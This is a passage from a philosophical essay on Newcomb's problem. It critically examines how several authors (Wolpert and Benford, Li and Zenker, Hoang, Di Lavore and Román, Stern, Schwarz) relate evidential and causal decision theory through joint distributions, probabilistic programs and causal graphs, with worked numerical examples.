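Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, and they call the assumption of perfect prediction a "red herring". Accuracy doesn't affect whether the two games are incompatible, because the proof works for any q above one half. But it does affect what Fearful should do, since his best act changes at q = 0.5005. If q is 0.5002, he expects $500,200 from one-boxing and $500,800 from two-boxing. Fearful and Realist then both take both boxes, and no paradox arises, although their games are still incompatible. Wolpert and Benford concede this in the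 opening sketch of their revised version, where Fearful one-boxes only if the predictor is accurate enough.

The revised version also says the payoffs are irrelevant, because they do not appear in the proof. But if the transparent box held $900,000 instead of $1,000, then at q = 0.9 Fearful would expect $900,000 from one-boxing and $1,000,000 from two-boxing, and he would again agree with Realist. The games would still be incompatible, so their incompatibility cannot by itself explain why one-boxers and two-boxers disagree.

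Wolpert and Benford claim that the paradox stays the same if time runs the other way. Neither game contains a variable for time, so the mathematics applies equally to a predictor who makes the "forecast" after the choice, or even watches the agent choose. In this version, Fearful worries that the predictor will see what he does, while Realist believes that he can hide his choice completely, so that the predictor has to guess. Wolpert and Benford rightly think the reversal makes the clash between these assumptions starker, since hardly anyone would take both boxes in front of a reliable observer who was about to fill the opaque one.

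That agreement is a problem for the claim, because the reversal changes CDT's advice. If an observer fills the opaque box after watching the agent and reads the choice correctly 90% of the time, the choice influences the contents. CDT then gives the same figures as EDT, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, whereas in the original order it favours two-boxing. The joint distribution is identical in both cases, so an analysis that treats them as the same problem leaves out whether the choice influences the contents, which the two-boxer's argument relies on.

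Causal decision theory (CDT) bases its recommendation on whether the agent's choice influences the contents of the box, and the order of events is a good but imperfect guide to that. If the predictor will fill the box tomorrow using only a brain scan from yesterday, the agent's choice today has no more effect on the contents than if the predictor had already filled it, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

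### Li and Zenker's version of the argument

Li and Zenker (2021), in *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, build on Wolpert and Benford and offer what they call a "crucial correction" to the proof. Their version does not need the table of accuracies. In the present notation it runs as follows:

1. Both factorisations describe the same joint distribution, so P(A)P(F | A) = P(F)P(A | F).
2. It follows that P(F | A) = P(F) exactly when P(A | F) = P(A).
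3. Two-boxers hold that the choice is causally independent of the forecast, so P(A | F) = P(A).
4. One-boxers hold that the forecast is very accurate, so P(F | A) ≠ P(F).
5. The commitments in steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

Steps 1 and 2 are sound and express the symmetry of statistical independence. They also generalise the original argument by letting the predictor's accuracy differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. But pure choices are still an exception. If an agent is certain to one-box and q is 0.9, then P(F = 1 | A = 1) and P(F = 1) are both 0.9, so accuracy does not guarantee the inequality in step 4. The predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is another counterexample if "accurate" means only that most forecasts come true.

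Step 3 contains the more serious error, because it infers statistical independence from causal independence. A barometer's needle and storms are causally independent but statistically dependent. Two-boxers likewise typically grant that the predictor is reliable, and so that P(A | F) differs from P(A), but deny that the choice affects the forecast. Nozick distinguished the two kinds of dependence in 1969, when he advised taking the dominant act whatever the conditional probabilities were, so long as they did not reflect an influence. Li and Zenker quote that passage, but their proof attributes to two-boxers an assumption that Nozick's advice does not require.

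Li and Zenker also calculate expected utility in an unusual way. They weight each payoff by the joint probability P(A, F), whereas EDT uses P(F | A). This multiplies EDT's value for each act by the probability that the agent performs it. In the running example, one-boxing gets 0.45 × $1,000,000 = $450,000, and two-boxing gets 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.45 × $1,000 = $50,500. Both figures are half of EDT's because p is 0.5, so one-boxing still ranks higher.

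The order can change with other values of p. Against a perfect predictor, the joint weights give M × p for one-boxing and K × (1 − p) for two-boxing, so they wrongly rank two-boxing higher when the agent's p is below about 0.001. In Realist's game, they can wrongly rank one-boxing higher. If P(F = 1) is 0.5 and p is 0.6, one-boxing gets $300,000 and two-boxing gets $200,400, although two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

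This does not change Li and Zenker's verdicts, because they ask which value of p the agent should set instead of comparing the two figures at a given p. Joint probabilities can answer that question if one adds the two figures, since their sum is the agent's overall expected payoff. The sum is highest at p = 1 in Fearful's game with a perfect predictor and at p = 0 in Realist's. However, Li and Zenker justify one-boxing on the grounds that p = 1 maximises the figure for that act. This would not be enough on its own, because p = 0 maximises the figure for two-boxing in the same game.

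Li and Zenker conclude from the supposed contradiction that Newcomb's problem lacks causal information, and that a single rational choice emerges once someone supplies it. They quote the philosopher Mark Sainsbury's related suggestion that people are drawn to expected utility to the extent that they imagine backward causation, and to dominance to the extent that they exclude it. This may well be true of some readers, but Nozick did exclude backward causation, as Wolpert and Benford acknowledge. His story leaves open how the predictor works, but neither theory's advice depends on that. CDT's advice depends on the fact that the choice does not influence the forecast, and EDT's on the fact that the gap is above 0.001. The theories still disagree when both facts are given.

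### The case that neither game describes

Neal objects that Realist's game discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's skill. He argues that the forecast can depend on the choice statistically but not causally, and that CDT is then right to leave P(F | A) out of its calculation. Two-boxers can therefore accept the left half of the table above and still take both boxes, without needing the right half, where CDT and EDT agree.

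A related objection is that both games leave out a common cause. Wolpert and Benford reason that two variables allow only two decompositions, but the usual story includes a third variable, the agent's earlier state, which the predictor examined. Suppose this state makes half the agents one-boxing types and half two-boxing types. The predictor identifies each agent's type correctly and forecasts accordingly, and 90% of each type act true to type. This gives the same joint distribution as the running example, with 0.45 in each cell where forecast and choice match. But a one-boxing type who takes both boxes will still find the opaque box full, so the choice does not influence the forecast.

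This story specifies everything that Wolpert and Benford ask for, including the graph and all the probabilities. If agents do not know their own type, EDT recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing. That contradicts the claim in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the question has a unique correct answer once the game is specified.

Wolpert and Benford's proof does refute one popular argument for two-boxing, which is that people have free will, so their choice must be independent of anything the predictor did. If that were true of agents in general, the predictor could not be reliable about both kinds of chooser. In the story with two types, P(A = 1 | F) is 0.9 under one forecast and 0.1 under the other, so those agents as a group lack the independence that Realist claims. This objection does not affect the dominance argument, which requires only that the contents of the box would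 be the same whichever act the agent performed.

Their two games may also explain some of the confidence that Nozick noticed on both sides. EDT and CDT agree that a reader who imagines that the choice affects the forecast should one-box, and that a reader who imagines an agent whom nobody can predict should two-box. But neither Wolpert and Benford nor Li and Zenker offer evidence about how many people picture the story either way. And philosophers who know that the forecast is both reliable and beyond the agent's influence still disagree about what to do.

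## What does a calculation that uses only probabilities recommend?

Wolpert and Benford set out to avoid causal concepts, but ended up using control over a distribution as one. Hoang (2020) tries to avoid them more strictly in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*. Hoang's agent assigns a probability to everything, including its own coming choice, and considers only what each choice would indicate about the opaque box. The recommendation depends on how much more the predictor knows about the agent's choice than the agent does.

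### An agent that forecasts its own choice

Hoang splits the agent into a belief system and a decision system. The belief system collects data, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and assigns a probability to each act the decision system might choose. The decision system then chooses one. The belief system does not know exactly how the decision system works, so it is rather like an outside observer.

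The belief system computes the expected payoff conditional on each act. Hoang says it "counterfactually prefers" the act with the highest expected payoff, but this is the comparison used in evidential decision theory (EDT), not Lewis's standard reading of a counterfactual.

Hoang uses the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example. Some observers argued that the economy would have suffered a similar blow without a lockdown and that, with public health added in, lockdown was very probably the better policy. Hoang writes this as a comparison between expected welfare given a lockdown and expected welfare given none. On its own, this comparison could mislead, because governments tend to lock down when a disease is spreading fast, so the absence of a lockdown is evidence of a milder epidemic. Hoang avoids this problem by requiring, in a footnote, that both expectations be conditional on everything known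 at the time, including the spread of the disease. The agent in Newcomb's problem cannot condition on the predictor's data, because it has not seen them.

Hoang requires the belief system to give each act a probability above zero, to avoid dividing by zero. Hoang considers this realistic because, even after a careful inspection of the decision system, the belief system cannot be certain that nothing will change in the seconds before the choice.

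### Deriving the rule

Hoang's predictor starts from the same prior probabilities as the belief system and has all of its data, plus more. From these data the predictor computes ω, the probability that the agent will one-box. It then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability ω, and puts the million in the opaque box if it does. F = 1 still means that the box is full, which now happens when the coin lands heads. If the predictor can simulate the agent exactly, ω is always 0 or 1, so the outcome of the toss is certain and the predictor is perfect, as in the original story.

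The belief system does not know ω, but it has expectations about it. Let p be the belief system's probability that the agent will one-box, and let σ² be the variance of ω, the average squared distance between ω and its mean. The conditional probabilities follow in six steps:

1. If the belief system learned ω, it would adopt that figure as its own, because the predictor has reasoned correctly from the same prior and more data. So P(A = 1 | ω) = ω.
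2. Averaging over the possible values of ω gives P(A = 1), so the mean of ω is p.
3. The coin makes P(F = 1 | ω) = ω as well, so P(F = 1) is also p.
4. Once ω is known, the choice and the coin are independent, and the probability of one-boxing with a full box is ω². The average of ω² is its squared mean plus its variance, so P(A = 1, F = 1) = p² + σ².
5. Dividing by P(A = 1) gives P(F = 1 | A = 1) = p + σ²/p.
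6. The other full boxes go to two-boxers, and their probability is p − p² − σ². Dividing by P(A = 2) gives P(F = 1 | A = 2) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

Hoang's printed proof of the last formula ends with a 1 where the first p should be, but the lemma itself is correct.

Subtracting the formula for two-boxers from the one for one-boxers gives the gap:

σ²/p + σ²/(1 − p) = σ²/(p(1 − p)).

EDT compares the gap with K/M, so it ranks one-boxing at least as high as two-boxing exactly when

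σ²/(p(1 − p)) ≥ K/M.

Suppose the belief system expects ω to be 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Then p is 0.5, and ω is always 0.4 away from its mean, so σ² = 0.16. The ratio is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, far above the threshold of 0.001. The joint distribution is:

| | F = 1 | F = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| A = 2 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

One-boxers find the box full 82% of the time and two-boxers 18% of the time, so the expected value of one-boxing is $820,000 and that of two-boxing is $181,000. If the predictor always forecast the more likely act instead of using the coin, its accuracy would be 0.9, and the values would be the familiar $900,000 and $101,000. The coin lowers the accuracy because it sometimes makes the predictor forecast the less likely act.

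### What the ratio measures

The ratio is the correlation coefficient between A, which is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 otherwise, and F, which is 1 if the box is full and 0 otherwise. Their covariance is P(A = 1, F = 1) − P(A = 1)P(F = 1) = p² + σ² − p² = σ². Each variable equals 1 with probability p, so each has variance p(1 − p), and the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, σ²/(p(1 − p)). For a predictor of fixed accuracy, the correlation varied with the share of one-boxers while the gap stayed the same. In Hoang's model, the correlation equals the gap because one-boxing and a full box are equally probable.

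The ratio also measures how much the predictor's extra data reduce uncertainty about the choice. Before the belief system learns ω, its variance for the choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in the example. After it learns ω, the variance would be ω(1 − ω), or 0.09 for either value of ω. The predictor's data remove 0.16 of the original 0.25, or 64%. Hoang reads the theorem this way, as a comparison between the predictor's information about the decision system and the belief system's.

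Hoang proves that giving the predictor more data can raise σ² but never lower it. For example, a predictor who would arrive at 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance has a σ² of 0.04 and a ratio of 0.16. With more data, 0.7 might become 0.9 with probability 3/4 and 0.1 with probability 1/4, while 0.3 might become 0.1 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 with probability 1/4. The predictor then ends up at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, as in the worked example, and the ratio rises to 0.64.

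The ratio reaches its upper limit of 1 when the data completely determine the choice. Hoang calls a predictor "quasi-omniscient" if the belief system rules out any ω between some small number δ and 1 − δ. The variance that remains after learning ω is then at most δ(1 − δ), so the ratio is at least 1 − δ(1 − δ)/(p(1 − p)). For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, this bound is above 0.99. Because the ratio cannot exceed 1, even with a quasi-omniscient predictor EDT would never favour one-boxing if the transparent box held more than the million.

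The other limit is σ² = 0, which occurs when the predictor has no more data than the belief system. The predictor's figure is then always p, and the box is full with probability p whatever the agent does. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, however large the other prize is. Even if the belief system assigns one-boxing a probability of 99%, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $991,000 for two-boxing. By these figures, the agent will probably do well, but by choosing the act with the lower expected value.

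A high rate of matches doesn't by itself change this, as the earlier predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone shows. If the agent is 99% sure to two-box and ω is always 0.01, the box's contents match the choice about 98% of the time, but the ratio is zero. When the agent is undecided, the predictor needs very little extra knowledge for EDT to recommend one-boxing. With p = 0.5, EDT switches to one-boxing once ω is either about 0.516 or about 0.484, instead of always 0.5.

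A predictor this good need not be supernatural. Hoang suggests that a philosopher who has posed Newcomb's problem to generations of students might be very good at predicting current students' answers. But the proof depends on the predictor having all of the agent's data and the same prior. Hoang expects the same pattern when each side knows things the other does not, but does not prove it.

### Does the theorem settle the dispute?

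Hoang thinks the theorem may explain some of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. People who assume that agents fully know what they will do rule out a predictor who knows better than the agent. People who assume an omniscient predictor leave out the cases in which it is wrong. Either assumption takes the problem outside the range where the conditional expectations are well behaved.

This can explain a disagreement between two people who both use EDT, but it does not affect the disagreement between EDT and CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept every step of the derivation and still take both boxes, because CDT recommends two-boxing for every value of σ². The agent's choice changes neither the predictor's data nor the coin, so CDT uses the same probability p of a full box for both acts. In the worked example, one-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

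Hoang's description of the two sides excludes this position. In it, the one-boxer holds that the expected payoff is M given one-boxing and K given two-boxing, while the two-boxer holds that the expected payoff is K higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing. Hoang rightly observes that they cannot both be right. But the two-boxer's claim is that two-boxing pays K more when the contents of the boxes are held fixed, which is not a claim about conditional expectations.

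### A problem in which the recommended act is always unlikely

Hoang also proves that no agent can always expect to do what its own conditional expectations recommend. Suppose the agent may take one of n closed boxes. A predictor with the belief system's data and prior calculates the probability that the belief system assigns to each choice. The predictor then puts a prize in the first box whose probability of being chosen is 1/n or less, and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because n probabilities all above 1/n would add up to more than 1.

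The belief system can repeat the calculation, so it can compute where the prize is. If it gives taking the first of two boxes a probability of 0.7 and taking the second 0.3, the prize is in the second box. The expected payoff is the whole prize conditional on taking the second box and nothing conditional on taking the first, yet the belief system gives the better choice a probability of only 0.3. With n boxes, it gives taking an empty box a probability of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten boxes.

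Programming the decision system to follow the recommendation would not help. If the belief system predicted this, its probability for the second box might rise to 0.95, and the predictor would put the prize in the first box. If the belief system assigns each box a probability of exactly 0.5, the predictor puts the prize in the first box and the agent has an even chance of getting it, which is the best it can expect.

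Hoang concludes that a decision may be best by the agent's own conditional expectations, but that no decision algorithm can guarantee this. Conditional expectations rank the acts given the agent's beliefs about what it will do. If acting on the ranking changes those beliefs, and a predictor responds to them, the ranking changes too.

CDT has the same difficulty. The belief system identifies which box holds the prize, and the agent's choice does not move it, so CDT ranks the boxes in the same way. The difficulty arises because the payoff depends on how probable the act was. Hoang contrasts the case with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI's environment can respond to what the agent does but not to the agent's uncertainty about what it will do, so the predictor in the proof could not exist there. Hoang doubts that real agents are protected in this way,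 since other parts of their environment can study them.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

In *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, Di Lavore and Román (2023) turn EDT into a procedure that a computer can run. They use category theory as an algebra of processes whose outputs feed into other processes. In a Markov category, processes can be random and one can copy or discard their outputs, but no process can fail, so there is no way to impose a condition such as "the forecast was right". Their partial Markov categories allow processes to fail, so they can include a step that compares two values and fails unless they are equal.

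Their Newcomb program, written in the language Haskell, evaluates an act as follows:

1. Generate a choice and a forecast independently, each with equal chances of one box and both boxes. The four combinations have probability 0.25 each.
2. Observe that the forecast equals the choice. The two combinations that do not match fail, and the remaining probabilities add up to 0.5.
3. Observe that the choice is the act under evaluation. One combination remains, with probability 0.25.
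4. Renormalise, which means dividing by the total that remains so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.
5. Calculate the expected payoff.

With the usual prizes, the result is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. A final function compares the two and returns one-boxing.

The table in step 1 is the one from Realist's game, in which nobody predicts anything, so the dependence between choice and forecast comes entirely from step 2. Tossing two coins 1,000 times and discarding the roughly 500 results in which they differ would produce the same dependence. The coins agree in every remaining case, although nobody predicted either result. Discarding the mismatches is a legitimate way to represent a perfect predictor, since EDT uses only the resulting joint distribution.

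Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, add a predictor who is right 80% of the time. Their program multiplies the probability of each matching combination of prediction and choice by 0.8 and that of each mismatch by 0.2. Each match then has 0.2 and each mismatch 0.05, and renormalising doubles these to 0.4 and 0.1. Their opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and their transparent box holds $1. One-boxing is worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, and two-boxing is worth 0.2 × $11 + 0.8 × $1 = $3. With the usual prizes, the values would be $800,000 and $201,000.

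The forecast is 80% accurate given the agent's choice only because the program starts with equal chances for the two forecasts. If it started with a 10% chance of a one-box forecast, the weights for a one-boxer would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for a full box and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an empty one, so only 31% of one-boxers would find the million. For two-boxers, the accuracy would be 97%. "Reliable" is therefore still ambiguous, but the ambiguity is now in the starting probabilities, which a reader of the program can see.

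Di Lavore and colleagues hope that "proper formalisation dispels confusion", and for several of their puzzles it does, but Newcomb's problem is harder. They write that a naive formalisation that ignores statistical correlations is generally accepted to give a wrong answer. But two-boxers can accept the first two steps of the program, including the correlation, and still object to the third.

### Is the agent's own act a piece of news?

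The program uses the same operation for the predictor's success and the agent's choice. The predictor's success is a fact about the agent's situation that the agent can learn from the story, whereas the choice is what the agent is trying to decide. Di Lavore and Román accept that EDT recommends the act that we would "observe to have done" in the best outcome.

The objection is that an agent should not treat its own act as news. Someone who hears that a stranger has taken one box can reasonably infer that the box was full. An agent that takes one box in order to draw that inference produces the evidence without changing the contents. Lewis criticized this as "managing the news". A one-boxer can answer that the news is accurate, since 90% of the people who take one box in the running example find the million.

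The objection is more persuasive in another of Di Lavore and Román's examples, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Smoking adds 1 unit of utility, and cancer subtracts 1,000. People who smoke are more likely to have the gene, so EDT recommends not smoking. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining does not remove the gene. Di Lavore and Román count this as a case in which CDT does better.

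Adding 1,000 to every entry in their payoff table for this example gives Newcomb's payoffs in thousands of dollars, with smoking in place of two-boxing and freedom from cancer in place of the full box. Adding a constant doesn't change what either theory recommends. If the joint probabilities are also the same, a calculation that uses only probabilities and payoffs must recommend either both one-boxing and abstaining or both two-boxing and smoking. Anyone who wants to one-box and smoke therefore needs to point to another difference between the cases. One possible difference is that smokers can feel the desire to smoke, and knowing about it may remove the correlation between smoking and the gene.

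Hoang does not answer the objection, but gives a reason for leaving interventions out, which is that a calculation using the do-operator is not "purely Bayesian". The do-operator is an addition to the laws of probability, and its results depend on a causal model of the problem. This explains what Hoang's theorem is about, but it is not an argument that conditional expectations give better advice. A Bayesian also need not accept EDT, since the weights on Lewis's dependency hypotheses are ordinary degrees of belief.

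Hoang's derivation also relies on the causal story in step 4, where the choice and the coin are taken to be independent once ω is known. The laws of probability don't require this independence. It is reasonable because neither the choice nor the coin influences the other, and nothing else affects both apart from what the predictor already knows.

Later work by Di Lavore and Román adds something close to an intervention to the same kind of program. In *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative*, Di Lavore, Román and Széles (2025) use the Monty Hall problem to show that the result can depend on when the program renormalises. A prize is behind one of three doors with equal chance, and the player picks the middle door. The host then opens one of the other doors, never revealing the prize. Here he opens the left one. He would do so with probability 1/2 if the prize were in the middle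 and with probability 1 if it were on the right, so the two cases have weights of 1/6 and 1/3. Renormalising at the end gives the right-hand door a probability of 2/3, so the player should switch.

If the program instead treats the host's move and its observation as a separate block, and renormalises within that block for each position of the prize, the host's probability of 1/2 becomes 1. The middle and right doors are then equally likely, and switching no longer helps. Di Lavore and colleagues interpret this as the case where someone forced the host to open the left door, so his move carries no information about the prize.

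The same change switches the program's recommendation in Newcomb's problem from one-boxing to two-boxing. In the earlier example, half the agents are one-boxing types, the predictor bases its prediction on an agent's type, and 90% of each type act as their type predicts. If the program observes the act and renormalises at the end, it returns EDT's values, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If it renormalises the choice separately for each type, both types keep their probability of one half, and the box is full with probability 0.5 under either act. The program then returns CDT's values, $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

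The match with an intervention is not perfect. The program drops any type that never performs the act, because that type has nothing left to renormalise. If every agent acted according to type, both versions of the program would give $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, but forcing an agent to one-box would not change the agent's type. Even when the program and an intervention agree, the programmer has to know which variables were already settled when the agent chose, and the joint distribution of A and F does not contain that information.

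## What does a causal graph add to the joint distribution?

A causal graph specifies what would happen if someone set the choice or the forecast from outside, which their joint distribution alone does not determine. Graphs that fit the same joint distribution can imply different results for such an intervention, so CDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on which graph is used.

### Three graphs for one table

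Any of these stories could lie behind the figures in the running example:

- Graph (a), choice → forecast. As in the time-reversed version of the problem, someone fills the opaque box after watching the agent, and reads the choice correctly 90% of the time.
- Graph (b), forecast → choice. The predictor tosses a coin to pick a forecast, fills the box to match, and slips the agent a drug that makes 90% of people choose as forecast.
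- Graph (c), choice ← earlier state → forecast. This is the earlier story of one-boxing and two-boxing types in equal numbers, whom the predictor always recognises and 90% of whom act true to type.

All of them give the same joint distribution. To find the effect of an intervention, we write that distribution as a product with one factor per variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. Setting A from outside deletes the factor for A and leaves the rest unchanged. With C for the agent's type, this gives:

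- Graph (a) has the factors P(A) and P(F | A). Deleting the first leaves P(F | A), so P(F = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.9 and P(F = 1 | do(A = 2)) = 0.1.
- Graph (b) has the factors P(F) and P(A | F). Deleting the second leaves P(F), so the probability of a full box is 0.5 under either act.
- Graph (c) has the factors P(C), P(A | C) and P(F | C). Deleting P(A | C) leaves the other two. One-boxing types always find the box full and two-boxing types never do, so the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 under either act.

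| Graph | Full box if set to one-box | Full box if set to two-box | CDT's value for one-boxing | CDT's value for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) choice → forecast | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| (b) forecast → choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| (c) common cause | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000 in all three graphs, because it uses only P(F | A). CDT's rule has the same form as the gap rule but replaces conditioning with intervention, so it recommends one-boxing exactly when P(F = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(F = 1 | do(A = 2)) exceeds K/M, or 0.001. That difference is 0.8 in graph (a) and zero in the other two.

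We could not tell which graph is right from records of A and F, however many we had, but we could from an experiment. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 500 people to one-box and 500 to two-box. Under graph (a), 450 of the one-boxers and 50 of the two-boxers find the box full. Under graphs (b) and (c), about 250 in each group do. To tell (b) from (c), the experimenter would have to set the forecast instead. If they set it to "one box" for a random group, 90% of that group would one-box under (b), but 50% would under (c).

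In Newcomb's story, the forecast comes before the choice, so graph (a) is impossible if causes must precede their effects. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) omits the arrow from choice to forecast for that reason. It also omits the opposite arrow, because an agent who does not know the forecast cannot respond to it. A common cause then has to explain the predictor's success, and both of Wolpert and Benford's games leave one out.

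### What a reliable predictor demands of the graph

These graphs assume the causal Markov condition, which means that a variable is statistically independent of everything except its own effects, given the values of its direct causes. It follows, as Stern explains in *The Chances of Choices*, that two variables can be statistically dependent only if one causes the other, if they share a cause, or if both influence a third variable whose value we already know. The causes may be indirect in each case.

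A graph that leaves A and F unconnected therefore cannot fit a reliable predictor. The online essay *Stuff That Makes Stuff Happen* lists the most direct ways to repair a graph that doesn't explain a correlation between two variables: add an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or a new variable with arrows to both. These are graphs (a), (b) and (c).

Dependence through a known common effect is less familiar. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives the example of Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers and then gets food poisoning. If she learns that the lunch was safe, she should suspect the dinner more, although neither meal affected the other.

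Discarding mismatched coin tosses, as in the earlier example, creates dependence in the same way. If a supposed predictor's record had been selected this way, a new agent who knew this would assign probability 0.5 to the box being full after either choice, so EDT and CDT would both recommend two-boxing.

In graph (c), the Markov condition also limits how unpredictable the agent can be. The earlier state must screen off the choice from the forecast. Among agents in a given state, let α be the share who one-box and β the share for whom the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Screening off makes the share of correct forecasts

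αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β),

which is a weighted average of α and 1 − α and so cannot exceed the larger of them. If 70% of the agents in some state one-box, a predictor who relies on that state can be right about at most 70% of them. An overall accuracy of 99% requires that no more than 1% of agents choose against the tendency of their earlier state. With a perfect predictor, the state has to settle the choice completely.

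### Is a choice an intervention?

The do-calculation treats the agent's choice as coming from outside the graph. *Conditioning and Intervening* (Meek and Glymour, 1994) argues that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is about whether this is correct. On its proposal, both camps can use Jeffrey's rule and choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility. They differ over whether to condition on the event of taking one box or on an action that brings that event about.

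We can represent such an action by adding a variable I to graph (c), with an arrow from I to A. When I = "one box", the agent takes one box whatever their type. Nothing in the graph causes I, so by the Markov condition it is independent of the type and the forecast. Conditioning on I = "one box" leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5, while conditioning on A = 1 raises it to 0.9. The same formula then gives CDT's values when we condition on I and EDT's when we condition on A.

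Hoang leaves interventions out on the grounds that they are not "purely Bayesian". But Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the thesis that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Once the graph includes the intervention variable I, we can calculate them by ordinary conditioning. The causal assumptions are in which variable I points to and in the absence of any arrow into I.

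Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the do-operator, is more critical of EDT than Glymour and Meek are. He distinguishes acts, which are events with causes like any other, from actions, which alter the model from outside. In a passage that the philosopher Roland Poellinger quotes, Pearl blames Newcomb's paradox on confusing acts with actions and calls EDT a "bizarre theory". He avoids the name "causal decision theory" because it might suggest that some noncausal theory could guide decisions.

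Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extended Glymour and Meek's proposal to agents with crystal balls or time machines. Stern reports that Hitchcock also recommends causal models for the more modest purpose of making explicit both the causal structure of a decision problem and the question the agent is asking about it.

Psychological evidence suggests that people tend to see their own choices as interventions. The probability of being over fifty given grey hair is high, but nobody expects to age by dyeing their hair grey. According to *Decision Making via Graphical Models*, people in experiments who believe that one thing causes another conclude that acting on the effect won't change the cause. The chapter traces Newcomb's problem to a clash between seeing the choice as an intervention, which it links to two-boxing, and seeing it as an observer would, as the effect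 of earlier events, which it links to one-boxing. But seeing the choice as an effect of earlier events doesn't have to lead to one-boxing, since graph (c) includes the causes of the choice and CDT still recommends two-boxing. The experiments also don't show whether people are right to see their choices as interventions when a predictor has studied them.

Agents have good reason to think they are not intervening. The forecast is independent of I, so agents who regard themselves as intervening must believe that the predictor could not foresee their choice. As Stern notes, they know that the predictor is good at foreseeing such choices and have no reason to think themselves exceptions. Exceptions would also have to be rare. An intervention that picked either act with equal chance, regardless of the agent's state, would go against the state's tendency at least half the time. If the predictor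 is right 99% of the time, the limit from the Markov condition implies that at most 2% of agents could be intervening in this way.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which nobody intervenes. The agent's earlier state fully determines the choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because the evidence about that state is imperfect. The agent still has a decision to make, just as a robot does. In another version, the mistakes come from random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense, since they set the choice independently of the earlier state, but the agent does not control them. It would therefore be odd to judge one-boxing by what happens when they occur.

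A two-boxer can reply that only an autonomous choice is a genuine choice, and that standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. Agents should then choose as if they were intervening, even though they might not be. Stern points out that, on this view, agents facing a reliable predictor should be confident that they are not making a genuine choice. Stern also considers a stricter condition, on which every option must have the same objective chance immediately before a genuine choice. This would help the argument for two-boxing, but it would give the agent the freedom of Wolpert and Benford's Realist, so a predictor working from earlier facts would be right about only half of all genuine choices.

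Stern argues in *Decision and Intervention* that agents should sometimes be uncertain whether their decisions are interventions. Let i be the agent's probability that their decision is an intervention, and suppose that interveners also one-box half the time. Conditioning on A then gives a gap of 0.8 × (1 − i), which exceeds 0.001 whenever i is below 0.99875. An agent who is 99% sure of intervening would therefore still one-box under Jeffrey's rule. To two-box, the agent would have to ignore the 1% chance that the decision is not an intervention, and Glymour and Meek's proposal does not by itself give a reason to do so.

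### When the agent does not know the chances

Even a true intervention can be statistically dependent on things it does not affect. In Stern's example, two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, which have no causal connection. The pessimist gives each event a probability of 0.8, and the optimist gives each 0.4. One of them is right, and we have no idea which, so the probability of bad air is 0.6. If we learn that it rains in New Orleans, the probability that the pessimist is right rises to 2/3, and the probability of bad air in Shanghai rises to about 0.67.

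Schwarz applies the same reasoning to interventions. In Newcomb's terms, suppose that the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, an intervention to one-box and a full box each have a chance of 0.9. On the second, each has a chance of 0.1. The intervention and the contents are independent on either hypothesis. But intervening to one-box is evidence for the first, so the probability of a full box given that intervention is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Hoang's worked example gave the same figure for the same reason, with ω in place of the hypotheses. An agent who conditions on interventions will therefore one-box, even though they are certain that the intervention does not influence the contents.

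Stern's earlier remedy, which Schwarz sets out, returns to Lewis's formula with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. If G is a causal graph together with its probabilities, the expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σ P(G) × Σ P(F = f | do(A = a), G) × U(a, f),

where the outer sum runs over the models and the inner one over the forecasts. The weights are P(G), so the evidence that an act provides about which model is right drops out.

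Schwarz argues that the do-operator is redundant in Newcomb's problem if we use one model in which the box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. We can do this because the box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. Within either model, the probability of a full box is the same whether we condition on the act or intervene, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more. The agent no longer has to be an intervener, which avoids the objection about predictable choices. The graph's only contribution to CDT is then an account of what the choice leaves fixed. A one-boxer can accept that account and still reject the weights P(G).

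### The smoking lesion

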